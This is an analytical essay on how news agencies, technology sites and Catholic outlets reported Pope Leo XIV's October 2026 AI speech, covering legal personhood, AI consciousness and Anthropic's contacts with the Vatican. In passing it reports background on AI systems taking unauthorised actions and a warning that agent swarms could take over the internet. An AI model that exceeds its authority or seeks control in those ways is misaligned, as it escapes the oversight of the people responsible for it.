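# Press and Public Reaction to Pope Leo XIV's "Tools, Not Persons" Speech on AI

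## What the pope said, and to whom

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV gave a short speech on artificial intelligence (AI) to researchers and other experts gathered at the Vatican to discuss it. Leo, an American with a degree in mathematics, has spoken about AI often since he became pope. He offered five "considerations", the second of which began with the words "machines are tools, not persons". News agencies, technology sites, Catholic outlets and newspapers in several countries reported the speech in quite different ways, as a call for international institutions, a warning against legal personhood for AI, a denial that AI is conscious, or a message to Silicon Valley. The speech is short enough to go through point by point and compare each story with the wording.

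### The meeting

Leo spoke in the morning in the Hall of the Consistory, a room in the Vatican's Apostolic Palace. In the official text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he credited the meeting to the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body. He did not mention the second sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) lists the institute as co-sponsor, and InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) names both organisers.

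The day let the Holy See's AI commission put questions to people who work in the field. The commission, which draws on several dicasteries (departments of the Vatican's administration), was still new. It was formed in May and first met on 17 June, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican AI commission holds 1st meeting*.

The outside experts listed in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute. In *Report from the Vatican* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a small private meeting earlier the same day. He commented at the meeting, and the speakers included Russell, Tegmark and Valérie Pisano, who has led the Montreal AI institute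 Mila.

None of the experts whom Catholic Culture and Marcus named works for a leading AI developer, so the group was not a cross-section of the AI world. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* quotes a statement in which Russell said that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and admit that success could well kill everyone. He wanted them to turn to systems "guaranteed to remain under control". Marcus told the private meeting that he agreed with Russell that the current path is "untenable", and with Pisano that people mistake one possible path for an inevitable one.

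The Vatican talks to the companies on other occasions. Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign its Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, and in May 2026 a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic helped present Leo's encyclical on AI. When critics objected to that invitation, the Academy's chancellor, Andrea Ciucci, replied that the Church needs to talk to those who create the technology because they "also have to bear responsibility". Leo's audience in October, though, was already worried, and he opened by saying he thought they shared a certain unease about how AI is developing. He said people can see which way to go but are not doing enough to get there.

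He then recalled his predecessor, Pope Francis, who spoke to the G7 leaders in June 2024. Francis had already called AI a tool, both fascinating and fearsome, and said that nobody should ever let a machine decide to take a human life. Leo called those words more relevant than ever.

### *Magnifica humanitas*

Leo had already written much of what he said that morning in *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent humanity"), his first encyclical. An encyclical is a long formal letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching, and the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) places such letters among the highest forms of papal document. Leo signed the letter, which is about 43,000 words long, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the upheavals of the Industrial Revolution. The Holy See Press Office's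 *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records its presentation on 25 May. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) summarizes its main point as being that AI can be useful but is never neutral, because a system carries the values of the people who design, finance, train and deploy it. One section of Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is headed "A valuable tool that requires vigilance". In the October speech, Leo told his listeners that he had tried to address the same questions in more depth in the letter. He cited thirteen of its numbered paragraphs, with at least one under each of the five considerations, and three of the considerations quote it directly.

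### The five considerations

The considerations themselves take up fewer than 450 words in English, and Marcus reproduced them in full.

Leo opened by claiming that the future of AI "is not pre-determined". People make the technology, so its future depends on what they choose, and he concluded that they have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject its applications". This asks for more than careful use, since rejecting an application means it should not go ahead at all. He also said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. That is close to Russell's position, without the talk of extinction. It is less clear whom Leo was asking to act. He said the responsibility falls on "we", and he criticised only those who see AI "merely as a race to be won", which could describe a government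 as well as a company.

In his second consideration, Leo covered three points in four sentences. He stated that machines are tools, not persons, and quoted paragraph 99 of the encyclical, which describes what AI systems lack. He then turned to the law.

In Catholic teaching, "person" has a theological meaning, and the encyclical has a section headed "The human person: image of the Triune God". The word also has a legal meaning, which covers anything that can hold rights and duties. A listener could take "not persons" in either sense, and Leo moved from one to the other without saying so.

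The quotation uses the older, non-legal sense of "person". In it, Leo says that "so-called artificial intelligences" do not "undergo experiences", have no body and do not "feel joy or pain". He adds that they do not mature through relationships or know "from within" what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Anyone can see that a chatbot has no body, but the claim that it feels no joy or pain is about an inner life, and philosophers and scientists dispute it. Leo offered no evidence for that claim in the speech, where he was restating his own teaching.

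He also stopped the quotation early. The essay *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* quotes more of the paragraph, which goes on to deny that AI systems have a moral conscience or "bear responsibility for consequences". Those words would have led naturally into the next part of the speech, which was about responsibility. Without them, the speech moved directly from joy and pain to legal status.

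"Today, some propose granting these systems rights, or even legal personhood," Leo continued, without saying who. He said this approach "risks obscuring human responsibility" and "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a ...".

### Experience and legal status

Whether it feels like anything to be an AI system, and whether one can suffer, are questions about the system itself. Legal personhood is about whether the law allows it to own property, sign a contract, sue, or be sued. A parliament can grant legal personhood by passing a statute, without changing whether the system can feel pain.

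The law already separates legal personhood from the capacity to feel. A company is a legal person, though nobody thinks it feels joy. Most legal systems treat a dog as property, with limits on what its owner may do to it, even though it feels pain.

Someone could accept every word of paragraph 99 and still favour legal personhood for AI. The paragraph's denial that AI systems have experiences is an objection to giving them rights because they may suffer, but not to giving them the legal standing of a company so that they can hold money, enter into contracts and pay for the damage they do.

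Leo's objection to legal personhood for AI would still hold if he were wrong that AI systems have no experiences. Suppose a hospital's AI system wrongly refuses a patient treatment. The patient can now sue the hospital or the firm that built the system. If the law treated the system as the party that made the decision, the hospital and the firm could both blame it, and the patient would have to sue a system that owned only what they had chosen to give it, whether or not it had feelings.

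Leo did not give an example of this kind. A defender of personhood could reply that lawmakers could require insurance or leave the maker liable alongside the machine, as courts sometimes hold a company's owners liable. Whether that would work depends on how the law is drafted. But the reply does not contradict Leo, who spoke only of what the approach "risks".

In the passage on personhood, Leo warned against recognising AI systems as persons in law, but he did not say that the law must never do so, nor did he ask any state to forbid it. He did use "must never" elsewhere, in the third and fourth considerations. His opposition to AI personhood was clear, but he based it on a likely bad effect on victims, which is a weaker statement than calling for a ban.

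### Weapons, benefits and institutions

Leo's third consideration, that "certain decisions must never be delegated", was his most concrete. He gave two examples: a person whose name is on a target list (a list of suspects, in the Italian version) and a person whose details are in a border control database. He said either may become "a mere data point", and that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must therefore stay under human oversight that is "effective, informed and responsible".

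The adjectives make the standard fairly strict. An officer who looks at each name on a machine-made list for only a few seconds before approving it is exercising some oversight, but it is hardly informed.

Leo then turned to weapons. He said AI must be "disarmed", a word from paragraph 110 of the encyclical, and encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons", which select and attack targets without a human deciding each attack. This was the only request in the five considerations that he addressed to an identifiable group of people and tied to a place and a month. His demand for oversight also covers systems the ban would not, such as border databases and software that draws up target lists for soldiers to act on.

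Leo's fourth consideration was that intelligent technologies must serve the common good. Quoting the encyclical, he said that justice requires access to the benefits of innovation, including care, knowledge and opportunities. He said that technology must not become an end in itself or serve "merely the interests of a privileged few", and that its benefits should go especially to those most in need. He did not say who the privileged few are or who is responsible for bringing this about. He had been more direct in the encyclical, where he wrote of "small but highly influential groups" able to steer economies and democratic processes to their own advantage.

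He introduced the last point as "a challenge, which is perhaps the most urgent". The Italian also has "perhaps" ("forse"). He argued that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that institutions able to put them into practice are missing, above all "effective international institutions that can safeguard the global common good". He said these would need shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability, and that people should be able to examine a decision about AI, challenge it where necessary and obtain a remedy for harm.

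Leo's request for institutions also responds to the worry about the faceless entity. Someone harmed by an AI system needs a human being or an organisation that must answer for the harm, and a body with the power to make them answer. Leo did not propose a treaty or a new agency, or say whether an existing body, such as the United Nations, could do the work. He did not address governments by name, but the request can only be meant for them, since nobody else can set up institutions of that kind.

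Given the reaction to the speech, a reader might expect several terms that do not appear in the greeting or the five considerations. Leo did not use the word "consciousness", although "do not undergo experiences" comes close to denying it. He did not mention AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), Silicon Valley, or any company. The only place he named in the five considerations was Geneva.

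## How the news agencies chose the main point

Few newspapers and websites keep a correspondent at the Vatican, so many rely on news agencies, which sell reports that other outlets print, translate or adapt. Two of the largest, the Associated Press (AP) in New York and Agence France-Presse (AFP) in Paris, reported Leo's speech on the day he gave it. AP led with the need for international institutions, and AFP led with the warning against giving AI rights or legal personhood.

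The lead, or opening, of a news report tells readers what the story is. When an agency editor chooses one, outlets in many countries repeat it, as they did with AP's coverage of Leo a month earlier. In *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*, AP's Nicole Winfield reported what he told journalists on the flight home from France in late September. Asked what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks from AI, he said that people should take the experts' concerns seriously, and that he did not think they were "fake news", "as some have said". He did not name President Trump in the remarks Winfield quoted. AP added the comparison, since Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax", and opened the headline with it. This was a reasonable interpretation of Leo's answer. The Chicago Sun-Times and ABC News (2026) both ran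 the story under that headline, so their readers learned first that the pope had contradicted the president.

Agency writers also put the most important facts first so that an editor short of space can cut from the bottom. AP put "tools, not persons" in the last paragraph of its October report. AFP put shared standards and independent oversight in the last two paragraphs of its own. A newspaper that cut either report from the bottom would have lost most of that report's coverage of the other agency's main point.

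### Two reports of the same speech

Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, ran AP's report as *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). The writer devoted the first three paragraphs to institutions and quoted in full Leo's sentence on standards, oversight and accountability. A paragraph on the meeting and another on the encyclical follow, and two short paragraphs at the end cover the rest of the speech.

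The Quebec news site Noovo Info carried AFP's French report as *Les agents d'IA sont «des outils, pas des personnes», met en garde* (2026). The quoted phrase means "tools, not persons". AFP's writer opened with personhood and quoted nearly all of Leo's second consideration, from the list of things AI systems lack to the warning about a "faceless entity". The writer then covered the other four considerations more briefly, in Leo's order.

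| | AP | AFP |
|---|---|---|
| AI's future is open | One sentence, without quotation | Quotation, including the duty to reject some applications |
| Machines are tools, not persons | Half a sentence in the last paragraph, without reasons | Lead, followed by long quotations |
| Some decisions must never be delegated | "Life-or-death decisions", in the last paragraph | Quotation on human oversight, and the call to ban autonomous weapons |
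| AI must serve the common good | Nothing from this part of the speech | One short quotation |
| Effective institutions are needed | Headline, first three paragraphs and last sentence | Standards, oversight, accountability and remedies, but no institutions |
| The meeting | Both sponsors and the Vatican's AI commission | The experts and their topic, but no sponsors |
| Background | The encyclical's call for regulation and for work toward the common good instead of profit | The encyclical's call to "disarm" AI, recent incidents and warnings from the industry |

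AFP covered more of the speech than AP, quoting from all five considerations where AP quoted only from the last. But AFP left out Leo's call for "effective international institutions", which AP had put first. The only institutions in AFP's report are the "public institutions" whose responsibilities the experts had come to discuss. A reader would learn that Leo wanted shared standards and independent oversight, which could also describe a scheme that AI companies set up for themselves, but not that he wanted new or stronger international bodies to provide them.

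AP reported that Leo opposed legal status for machines but left out his reason, which was accountability. Without it, his objection looks like a purely religious one about what a person is. AP also left out the denial in paragraph 99 that AI systems feel joy or pain, so its report offers almost nothing to a reader interested in AI consciousness.

Neither agency mentioned Geneva, though an editor could reasonably have led with Leo's appeal to the states due to meet there, since the meeting was only weeks away. AFP reduced the appeal to a phrase about Leo repeating his call for a ban on autonomous weapons, and AP did not mention weapons. Both also left out his examples of the target list and the border database, which would have shown readers that he was talking about systems governments use as well as products companies sell.

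The agencies also chose different background. AFP reported that the debate about AI's risks had intensified in recent months, after several incidents in which systems took unauthorised actions and after "apocalyptic" warnings from people in the industry. Leo did not mention any incidents in the speech, but this background made his remarks on responsibility read like a response to the recent ones.

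AP already had similar material. In September, Winfield had reported that Anthropic and other AI companies were calling for a slowdown. She had also reported a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might within six to twelve months be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. AP used none of this in October. It also changed its summary of the encyclical, keeping the call for "robust regulation" but replacing the call for a slowdown with one for developers to put the common good before profit. The letter is long enough to support both summaries, but the second better suited a story about institutions.

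AP's lead better conveys what Leo wanted his listeners to do, since he singled out institutions himself. AFP's choice is easier to defend as news. In the English text that Marcus reproduced, Leo tied his call for institutions to three paragraphs of the encyclical, so he was returning to something he had published in May. He gave no paragraph number for the two sentences on rights and personhood. He may have raised that subject before, but those sentences were more likely to be new. They are also easier to explain to someone who has never thought about AI governance.

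### What the agencies changed in the wording

A news report can fairly leave out details of a speech if readers still learn what the speaker claimed and roughly how strongly he claimed it. Only some of the agencies' changes meet that standard.

Leo called the lack of institutions "perhaps the most urgent" challenge. AP quoted "most urgent" in its headline, first sentence and last sentence, but left out "perhaps" each time. The omission is forgivable in a headline, but the text had room for the word. AP's last sentence also said Leo ranked the need for institutions first "among all the challenges facing the AI field", when he had only suggested that it might rank first.

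AP makes a smaller slip in its opening sentence, where it describes the challenge as being to "identify" international institutions. This suggests that suitable ones already exist, whereas Leo said that we need them. AP corrects the impression in its next sentence, which describes the institutions as missing.

The headline has a similar problem. Leo argued that people already know many of the ethical principles but lack the institutions to apply them. A reader could take "need for institutional ethical framework" to mean nearly the reverse, that nobody has yet worked out the ethics. AP explained Leo's argument properly in its second paragraph, but some readers see only the headline.

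AP's change to the passage on personhood matters more. According to AP, Leo stressed that machines "should not be granted legal status". He actually said that granting them rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility". AP was right that Leo opposes the idea, but it replaced his warning about consequences with a flat rule. "Legal status" is also too broad, because even a car has legal status as property, and Leo was not objecting to that.

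In the same sentence, AP wrote that machines should not be "delegated to make life-or-death decisions". Leo had been stricter here, saying that certain decisions "must never be delegated", and he had included decisions about freedom as well as life. AP made his warning firmer and his prohibition milder, so readers could not tell that he had stated the prohibition more strongly than the warning.

AFP quoted the warning accurately, including the word "risks", but its lead narrowed the subject from Leo's "so-called artificial intelligences" and "these systems" to AI agents. Leo's wording also covers companion chatbots that only talk. These are not agents because they carry out no tasks, though some of their users might want them to have rights. AFP kept "these systems" when it quoted him further down, so a reader of the whole report could notice the difference.

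AFP's lead also has Leo saying that responsibility for the agents' actions must clearly lie with their human creators, but he said only "human responsibility" and did not specify whose. In the earlier example of a hospital whose AI system wrongly refuses a patient treatment, Leo's phrase can cover the firm that built the system, the hospital that bought it and the manager who told staff to follow it. AFP's wording points only to the firm, as the system's creator. Leo did not answer the legal question of how to divide liability between a product's maker and its users. His closest remark, at the opening of the speech, was that human beings develop AI and that its future depends on "the choices we make", which concerns the technology's direction rather than who pays for an accident.

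AFP's change alters Leo's meaning more than any other in the two reports. He worried that people might lose sight of responsibility, but AFP attributed to him a rule for assigning it. The agency put that rule in its first sentence, where other outlets were most likely to copy it.

Two of AFP's other changes are fairer. It reported that Leo repeated his call to ban lethal autonomous weapons. He had encouraged "concrete steps toward" a ban, so he presumably wants one. AFP also shortened "perhaps the most urgent" to "urgent", which is accurate but leaves out the special weight Leo gave the point. AP had overstated that weight.

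### New headlines on the same text

Newsday seems to have published AP's report unedited. The tags on Newsday's page include "AP A-Wire" and "Wires bot", which suggests that software posted the story as it came in. More people handled AFP's report.

Noovo Info probably kept AFP's headline as well as its text, since a nearly identical headline appeared on a Lithuanian news site. 15min's *Popiežius perspėja* (2026), whose full headline means "The pope warns: AI agents are tools, not persons", has an opening that matches AFP's. Leo's sentence was about "machines", but the headline applies it to "AI agents", AFP's term, which narrows a general statement to a particular kind of AI product.

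Noovo added a paragraph of its own halfway down the report, between Leo's warning about personhood and his call for oversight. The paragraph, in italics and apparently the caption to a Noovo video, is about the heads of AI companies adopting a non-binding code of conduct with Trump's approval. Leo didn't mention the code, but a reader could easily take the speech as a reply to it.

Perfil's *León XIV alertó sobre el poder de los agentes de IA* (2026), published in Argentina, opens with paragraphs that match AFP's almost phrase for phrase, including the words "human creators", and credits its photograph to AFP. Its headline translates as "Leo XIV warned about the power of AI agents", but those paragraphs are about rights, responsibility and what machines lack, not power. In the speech, Leo did compare a reliable system with an "exceptionally powerful" one that nobody can control, but he said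 this under his first consideration and about AI in general. Perfil's page address still contains a milder phrase, "León XIV on the future of AI", which was probably the original headline. If so, an editor replaced a vague headline with a more alarming one without changing the story.

AFP's Japanese-language service made the message stronger in another way, by presenting a warning about a risk as a rule. In the headline of AFPBB News' *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026), the pope argues that AI "should not be given" legal personhood or rights, though the lead still describes a warning. AP's editors had made the same change in English.

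AFP's version was also online early. Perfil published it at 13:32 Rome time and Noovo less than an hour later, while Newsday did not post AP's report until 19:11. AP may have sent its report to subscribers well before that. Even so, AFP's story about personhood had several hours to circulate before Newsday's readers saw AP's story about institutions.

InfoVaticana, a Spanish-language Catholic site, led with personhood and stayed close to Leo's wording. It opened by reporting that he had warned of the "risks" of attributing rights or legal personality to AI "systems", then went straight on to decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force. Catholic Culture did not choose a main point. Its headline accurately reported that the pope had offered scientists five considerations, but did not name any of them.

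## Gizmodo and the reading of the speech as a denial of AI consciousness

Gizmodo, an American technology site, wrote its own report instead of running an agency's. Tom McKay's *Pope Leo XIV Reminds World That AIs Aren't Conscious Beings* (2026) links to the Vatican's English text and quotes from all five considerations. It was published just before midnight in New York on 30 October, about fifteen hours after Perfil published AFP's story. The article covers the Geneva meeting, the target list and the border database, none of which AP or AFP had mentioned. Its headline, however, gives the impression that the pope spoke mainly about consciousness, a word he did not use.

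### How McKay arranged the speech

The second half of the headline is "Urges Autonomous Weapon Ban". Leo's stated reason for the ban was that a person can become a mere data point, so human beings must keep control of decisions about life, freedom and force. A reader of the full headline could conclude instead that he wants the ban because machines are not conscious. But a machine with feelings could still pick the wrong target, and someone would still have to answer for it.

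The verb "reminds" presents AI's lack of consciousness as an established fact that people have forgotten, whereas "says" would have presented it as the pope's opinion.

The subheading reads, "Leo is not the biggest fan of claims that computers have souls." Leo did not mention souls either, and in Catholic thought having a soul is not the same as being conscious. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whose work still shapes Catholic teaching, held that plants and animals have lower kinds of souls and that only the human soul survives death. On that view, a dog feels pain without having an immortal soul, so denying that computers have immortal souls would not settle whether they can feel anything.

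McKay began the article itself with Leo urging the nations of the world to "disarm" AI, then wrote that he wanted global institutions, and only then that he had "shot down claims of AI personhood". Scribner (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI lacks the "spark of humanity"*, reported for Axios that in the encyclical Leo wanted to disarm the technology to stop it "from dominating humanity". AI could do that without weapons, so McKay was right to treat the weapons ban as one part of disarming AI.

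After the opening, McKay followed the order of Leo's speech. He quoted the first consideration at length but stopped before the criticism of people who see AI "merely as a race to be won". He quoted the fourth, on the common good, briefly and joked that it was "nice, but a bit of a stretch goal". He quoted the call for institutions almost in full, though he introduced it as the "biggest current need" and, like AP, left out Leo's "perhaps".

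He also changed a detail in the third consideration, writing that Leo had cited "AI-built target lists", which he said probably meant systems that select targets for air or drone strikes. Leo spoke only of a person "placed on a target list" and did not say who or what had compiled it. McKay's reading is reasonable for a speech about AI, and he marked the part about strikes as a guess. But in the Italian text Leo refers to a list of suspects, which sounds more like police work and fits better beside a border database. "AI-built" also leaves out lists compiled by hand. A police officer may have typed in a name years before anyone connected the list to an AI system that scans faces at an airport, and the traveller whom the system stops has still become a data point.

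McKay's asides are mostly about Silicon Valley. He wrote that the warning about a "faceless entity" feels "pretty much like a direct response" to people there who insist that today's language models have become conscious. The reading is plausible, but Leo named nobody. Leo's remark about a race, which McKay left out, fits AI companies at least as well.

He had less support for calling it "clear" that Leo links the companies' conduct directly to the delusions that some users develop about their chatbots, because Leo didn't mention users or delusions in the speech. Leo came closer in May, in posts quoted by TheWrap, when he warned that people without real relationships may lose the desire to form them and that easy help from AI can encourage "excessive reliance". But those posts are about loneliness and dependence, and someone can depend on a chatbot while knowing that it is a program.

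### A warning about law becomes a warning about belief

McKay's most serious change is in one sentence, where he reported Leo as saying that people who treat AI as if it has conscious experiences risk "obscuring human responsibility" and leaving victims to face a faceless entity. In the English text that Marcus reproduced, the warning begins with "such an approach", which refers to the proposal to grant AI systems rights or legal personhood. McKay left out that proposal and every mention of rights or the law.

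AFP's lead, which Perfil carried, kept the legal subject of the warning but altered what Leo said about responsibility. McKay did the reverse. His error is hard to notice because his quotations are all accurate.

The change moves the danger from what legislators might do to what people believe. If a woman believes her companion chatbot is unhappy and the chatbot then gives her dangerous medical advice, her belief does not affect the liability of the company that runs it. But if a parliament had made the chatbot a legal person, the company could argue that she should sue the chatbot instead.

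McKay's version is defensible as an opinion. People who think of a system as a mind may blame it for harm instead of the company, and a company can encourage this by saying the model "decided". Many supporters of AI rights also start from the belief that AI may have experiences. Leo might agree with all of this, but he did not say it in the speech.

The difference matters most to people who are unsure whether AI can suffer. In McKay's version, a company that treats its model gently in case it can suffer is already helping to obscure responsibility. Leo's wording does not apply to that company unless someone proposes giving the model rights.

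### The case for the headline

The headline has better support than the paraphrase. Philosophers usually call a being conscious if it has any experiences at all. In paragraph 99 of the encyclical, which McKay quoted exactly as Leo had, the pope denies that AI systems "undergo experiences" or "feel joy or pain". By that definition, "AIs aren't conscious beings" is a fair summary of what Leo believes.

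The Italian is slightly less blunt than the English. In it, AI systems "non vivono una esperienza" (literally "do not live an experience") and "non attraversano la gioia e il dolore" ("do not pass through joy and pain"). It would be a strained interpretation to take this as denying only a human way of living through events, over time and in a body, while leaving open some more limited kind of sensation. The English "feel" makes that interpretation even harder to support.

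Gizmodo had read the paragraph this way since May. Its article *Anthropic Is Playing Both Sides of the AI Spirituality Debate* says that the pope "explicitly states that AI systems cannot be conscious entities". This is stronger than what Leo wrote, because "do not undergo experiences" describes current AI systems, while "cannot" also rules out consciousness in future ones. McKay's "aren't" is closer to the original.

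The headline gives AI consciousness far more weight than Leo did. Only one of his quoted sentences is about AI's inner life, and it leads into an argument about responsibility.

### Anthropic and the pope's advisers

McKay had a recent reason to treat consciousness as the newsworthy part of the speech. On 29 September, Elizabeth Dias, the national religion correspondent of The New York Times, reported that Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had discussed AI consciousness with religious scholars in private meetings and calls. *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV's AI Encyclical* (Hale, 2026) quotes Dias as reporting that the discussions were meant to raise the possibility that Claude models "might be conscious or have moral status". A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, whatever its legal status.

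Dias's newspaper spoke to twenty people, according to a summary by the Polish technology site WP Tech, *Gigant próbował przekonać Watykan. Chodzi o świadomość maszyn* (2026). Anthropic had been inviting scholars and clergy from more than fifteen religious traditions to its offices since autumn 2025. It paid for their travel and had them sign confidentiality agreements, which it said it lifted this summer.

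Anthropic's Catholic contacts began in December, when Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, visited the company with Brendan McGuire, a priest who co-founded an institute run jointly with a Vatican department. Green described the visit to Religion News Service as an "exploratory meeting" (*Why Anthropic is helping unveil the pope's new encyclical on AI*, 2026). A second meeting followed in January, and then a series of meetings that each lasted several days. The meetings covered other subjects besides consciousness. About fifteen religious thinkers met the company in late March and discussed how to teach a chatbot to be good, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*.

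Vatican officials invited Anthropic to help present the encyclical because the company seemed to put ethics first, according to Hale's account of Dias's report. Cardinal Michael Czerny asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who declined, and his co-founder Christopher Olah went instead. Olah saw an advance copy a few days before the event. Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious* quotes the newspaper's account, in which the pope's "strong position against A.I. consciousness" alarmed Olah so much that he suggested Anthropic withdraw. He went ahead because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns, according to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026).

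Once in Rome, Olah and his colleagues privately urged papal advisers not to dismiss the idea, two participants told Dias. Leo's position did not change, but he had signed the letter ten days before the launch, too early for the lobbying to affect it. Anthropic's failure to persuade him that week therefore does not show that he had considered the arguments and rejected them. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) publicly thanked Olah for coming and accepted his invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak".

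Olah's alarm is also good evidence that Gizmodo's headline was accurate. He too understood paragraph 99 as a denial of AI consciousness, even though he had every reason to hope it meant something milder.

Within days of Dias's report, other writers were presenting the pope and Anthropic as opponents. *Could AI be conscious?* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, said in its subheading that Leo had "shut down Anthropic's claims" that models might become self-aware. Dias had described Anthropic as asking people to consider the possibility, which is weaker than claiming it.

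Leo himself added to the impression that he had denied AI consciousness when he posted on X on 2 October about an "ontological difference" (a difference in what things are) between art and what a machine generates. The post did not mention experience or feeling, but Scribner nevertheless gave Dias's report as background to it. A week later, *Pope Leo XIV activates the Vault of Humanity* (Berman, 2026) directly contrasted the post with Olah's views. Berman also wrote that Anthropic thinks of its product "in terms of personhood", and supported this with a rabbi's remark that the company was treating it "like a conscious being". McKay's article, three weeks later, confused personhood with consciousness in the same way.

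Leo may have had Anthropic in mind in October, as McKay's remark about Silicon Valley suggests. If so, only part of the second consideration is a reply to the company. Paragraph 99 rejects a possibility that Olah hoped the Vatican would leave open. The warning about legal personhood doesn't address his request, because in the published accounts of Dias's report he asked the pope's advisers to take AI consciousness seriously, not to support legal standing for AI.

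Technology readers elsewhere got a different account of the speech. Noovo Info ran AFP's report, with its warning about rights and personhood, in its technology section. Four days before Dias's report appeared, The Next Web had covered an earlier speech by Leo to UNESCO. *Pope Leo at UNESCO* (Stanciuc, 2026) also discussed what machines lack, reporting his argument that AI can correlate data but cannot answer what life means. But its headline contrasted machines that people call "intelligent" with people who "get discarded", which shifted the focus to how society treats human beings.

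### What the speech settles about consciousness

Olah leads Anthropic's work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Hale quotes his remarks at the encyclical's launch, where he described repeatedly finding states inside AI models that "functionally mirror" emotions such as joy, fear and grief. A state functionally mirrors fear if it does what fear does, such as making a system avoid whatever triggered it. WP Tech reports that Anthropic also told visiting scholars about "emotion vectors", patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers match to particular emotions.

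Leo and Olah could both be right. Leo denied that AI feels joy or pain, and Olah reported states that behave like joy and fear. These claims conflict only if a state that does everything fear does must also be felt. Functionalist philosophers, who define mental states by what they do, tend to think it must. Their critics reply that a computer can simulate a storm in every detail without anything getting wet, and that feeling may depend on a living body. Leo mentions AI's lack of a body and its lack of experiences in the same sentence, but he does not say that one explains the other.

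A model's statements about itself are weaker evidence. The scholars also saw a slide showing output in which a model had written "I am a disgrace" about fifty times. People write such things when they are ashamed, so a system trained on human writing could produce the sentence whether or not it felt shame.

A more modest reply to Leo is that nobody knows whether AI is conscious. In WP Tech's summary, one of Anthropic's founders told The New York Times that it is not certain whether AI models are conscious, and that he wanted an honest answer whichever way it came out. One can question Leo's certainty without claiming that Claude feels anything, so people who doubt that AI is conscious can make the same reply. The Gizmodo writer in May thought the chances of current designs becoming conscious were "slim to none", which is still weaker than the flat denial in paragraph 99. That writer favoured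 treating AI with respect anyway, for the sake of the people using it.

Mois Navon, a rabbi and former computer engineer who wrote a doctoral thesis on the ethics of machine consciousness, did not believe that Claude was conscious. But he argued that if it were, making it work without pay could amount to slavery.

Leo's warning about victims describes the opposite risk. A legislature could guard against both by forbidding cruelty to AI systems, as many countries forbid cruelty to animals, while still holding companies liable for everything their systems do.

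The phrase "tools, not persons" also leaves no clear place for animals. A dog is not a person, but few people would call it merely a tool, because it can suffer. A machine that could suffer would not fit either word well. Catholic thinkers can draw on existing work about animals to address this question. Charles Camosy, the bioethicist who put Green in touch with Anthropic, has long argued that the Church's teaching on dignity should change how people treat animals.

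Paragraph 99 already carried the authority of an encyclical for Catholics, and Leo did not add to that authority by repeating it to a room of experts. The Church claims authority over faith and morals, and theologians could disagree about how far this extends to what happens inside a particular machine. The speech contains no argument about consciousness for non-Catholics to assess, but it does show that Leo was still willing to repeat the sentence that had alarmed Olah, five months after Anthropic lobbied his advisers and a month after the lobbying became public.

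## Letters from Leo, the American Catholic press and the message to Silicon Valley

Like McKay, who remarked that Leo seemed to be answering people in Silicon Valley, some American Catholic writers have connected Leo's statements on AI with the technology industry. Christopher Hale, who founded Letters from Leo, an American newsletter about the pope, has done so since the second month of the papacy. Another writer asked Leo to go to California. The October speech only partly supports this connection. Leo criticised attitudes that are easy to find in the industry, but he asked only governments to take specific action.

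### Hale's newsletter

Hale says *Letters from Leo* covers how Leo's papacy "intersects with American politics, faith, and the digital age" during Donald Trump's presidency. By September 2026 the newsletter had more than 36,000 subscribers, some of them paying. Fortune (2026) describes Hale as a political consultant. He also openly supports the pope and asks readers to subscribe to "support this movement". His subject gives him good reason to look for an American angle in whatever Leo says, and on AI the obvious one is Silicon Valley.

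In June 2025, Hale (2025), in *Pope Leo Has Entered the AI Debate. Silicon Valley Should Listen*, compared Leo with Leo XIII, who defended workers during the Industrial Revolution. That headline gave Hale's own advice to the industry, but by December he was presenting the pope himself as speaking to it. The subheading of Letters from Leo's *Pope Leo: AI Must Serve Humanity* calls Leo's words "a message to tech leaders" and adds that the theme had earned him "ridicule from Silicon Valley".

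Hale gave a broader answer when the encyclical came out in May 2026. He told PBS that the pope was addressing two main audiences, "the government here in Washington and around the world" and Silicon Valley. Writing in the National Catholic Reporter in August, Sergi (2026) named much the same people, with Washington policymakers ahead of Silicon Valley executives and developers. Hale also said that the biggest part of the encyclical was about war. If he is right, governments are at least as important an audience as companies, since they order the weapons and decide when to use them.

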